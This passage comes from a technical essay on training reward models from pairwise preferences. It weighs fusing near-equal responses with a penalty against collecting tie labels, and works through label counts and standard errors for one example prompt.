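A and B fuse once $\lambda$ reaches 0.32, so this tie is not a close call, and C and D stay clearly apart. The refitted scores suit the second stage better, because they undo most of the shrinkage. Since the overall level for each prompt is arbitrary, the network should learn the differences, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\big[(r_i-r_j)-(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j)\big]^2.$$

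The target margin is 0 for A against B and 1.05 for A against C. Both targets are finite, unlike the target for a single win, and the loss pulls back any margin that overshoots its target.

Both stages have precedents, though not in this combination. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) ranks a language model's moral arguments in a tournament, estimates their strengths with the Rao-Kupper model, and uses those strengths, minus a length penalty, as rewards. A prior keeps undefeated arguments from getting infinite scores, but it does not fuse any scores. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a language model to match a reward model's scores instead of fitting the preference labels directly. This did about as well as direct methods on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. The published version, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, adds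 that the approach still depends on learning a reliable reward model from noisy preferences.

In the two-stage design, that reliability depends on having many labels. The example needs 600 judgements for one prompt, so 40,000 judgements, enough to label 40,000 pairs once each, would cover only 66 prompts. Even then, the tie between A and B is imprecise. The estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 0.16, so at $\lambda = 3.84$ the fit would fuse them for any estimated gap up to about 0.32, or a preference of 58:42. If the true preference were 60:40, it would still fuse them nearly 30% of the time. Lowering the limit to 55:45 while still fusing equal responses 95% of the time takes roughly 250 judgements per pair, or 1,500 per prompt. With only 10 judgements per pair, the same 40,000 judgements would cover 666 prompts, but the fit would fuse responses with an estimated preference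 of up to about 73:27.

Language models could supply the judgements more cheaply. But if the same model judges the same pair 100 times, its judgements repeat the same errors, and the fit would treat them as 100 independent judgements.

Fusing may also add little. In the example it changes the target for A against B from 0.09 to 0, and a network's own errors would probably be larger than that. Most of the improvement over ordinary training would come from having 100 judgements per pair. With 10 judgements, fusing would remove much more noise but also erase many real differences.

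### Penalty or tie labels

Establishing that two responses are nearly equal takes far fewer judgments with recorded ties than with forced choices. Twenty unanimous verdicts of "same" are about as good evidence of near-equality as 550 forced choices, though the saving is smaller when equal responses get that verdict only half the time. A single recorded tie also provides evidence about its own pair, which a uniform penalty cannot do.

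Few datasets include tie labels. Liu and colleagues name this scarcity, and the cost of collecting human-labelled ties, as the main limitation of their work. Where tie labels exist, the reported results are encouraging. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the ordinary loss often gave tied pairs sizeable margins, and that the Rao-Kupper loss brought those margins close to zero while keeping the margins for decisive pairs large. *SoliReward* (2025), also on video, adds what it calls win-tie pairs to Bradley-Terry training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the reward model separated the best samples less sharply and gave better results when used to train a video generator.

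Tie labels are less reliable when raters are careless or disagree about how small a difference counts as a tie. The penalty does not depend on how raters use a tie button, but it can treat responses as tied only because there is too little evidence to separate them. With pilot weights, it can also erase differences that the pilot failed to learn. Neither approach helps with a flaw that all the raters miss.

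A developer who has some tie labels could also apply the absolute-value penalty only to the pairs labelled as ties, since its gradient, unlike that of the tie losses, does not shrink as the difference between the two rewards approaches zero. Pairs with a clear winner would not be penalised, and the developer would not need a pilot to choose the weights.
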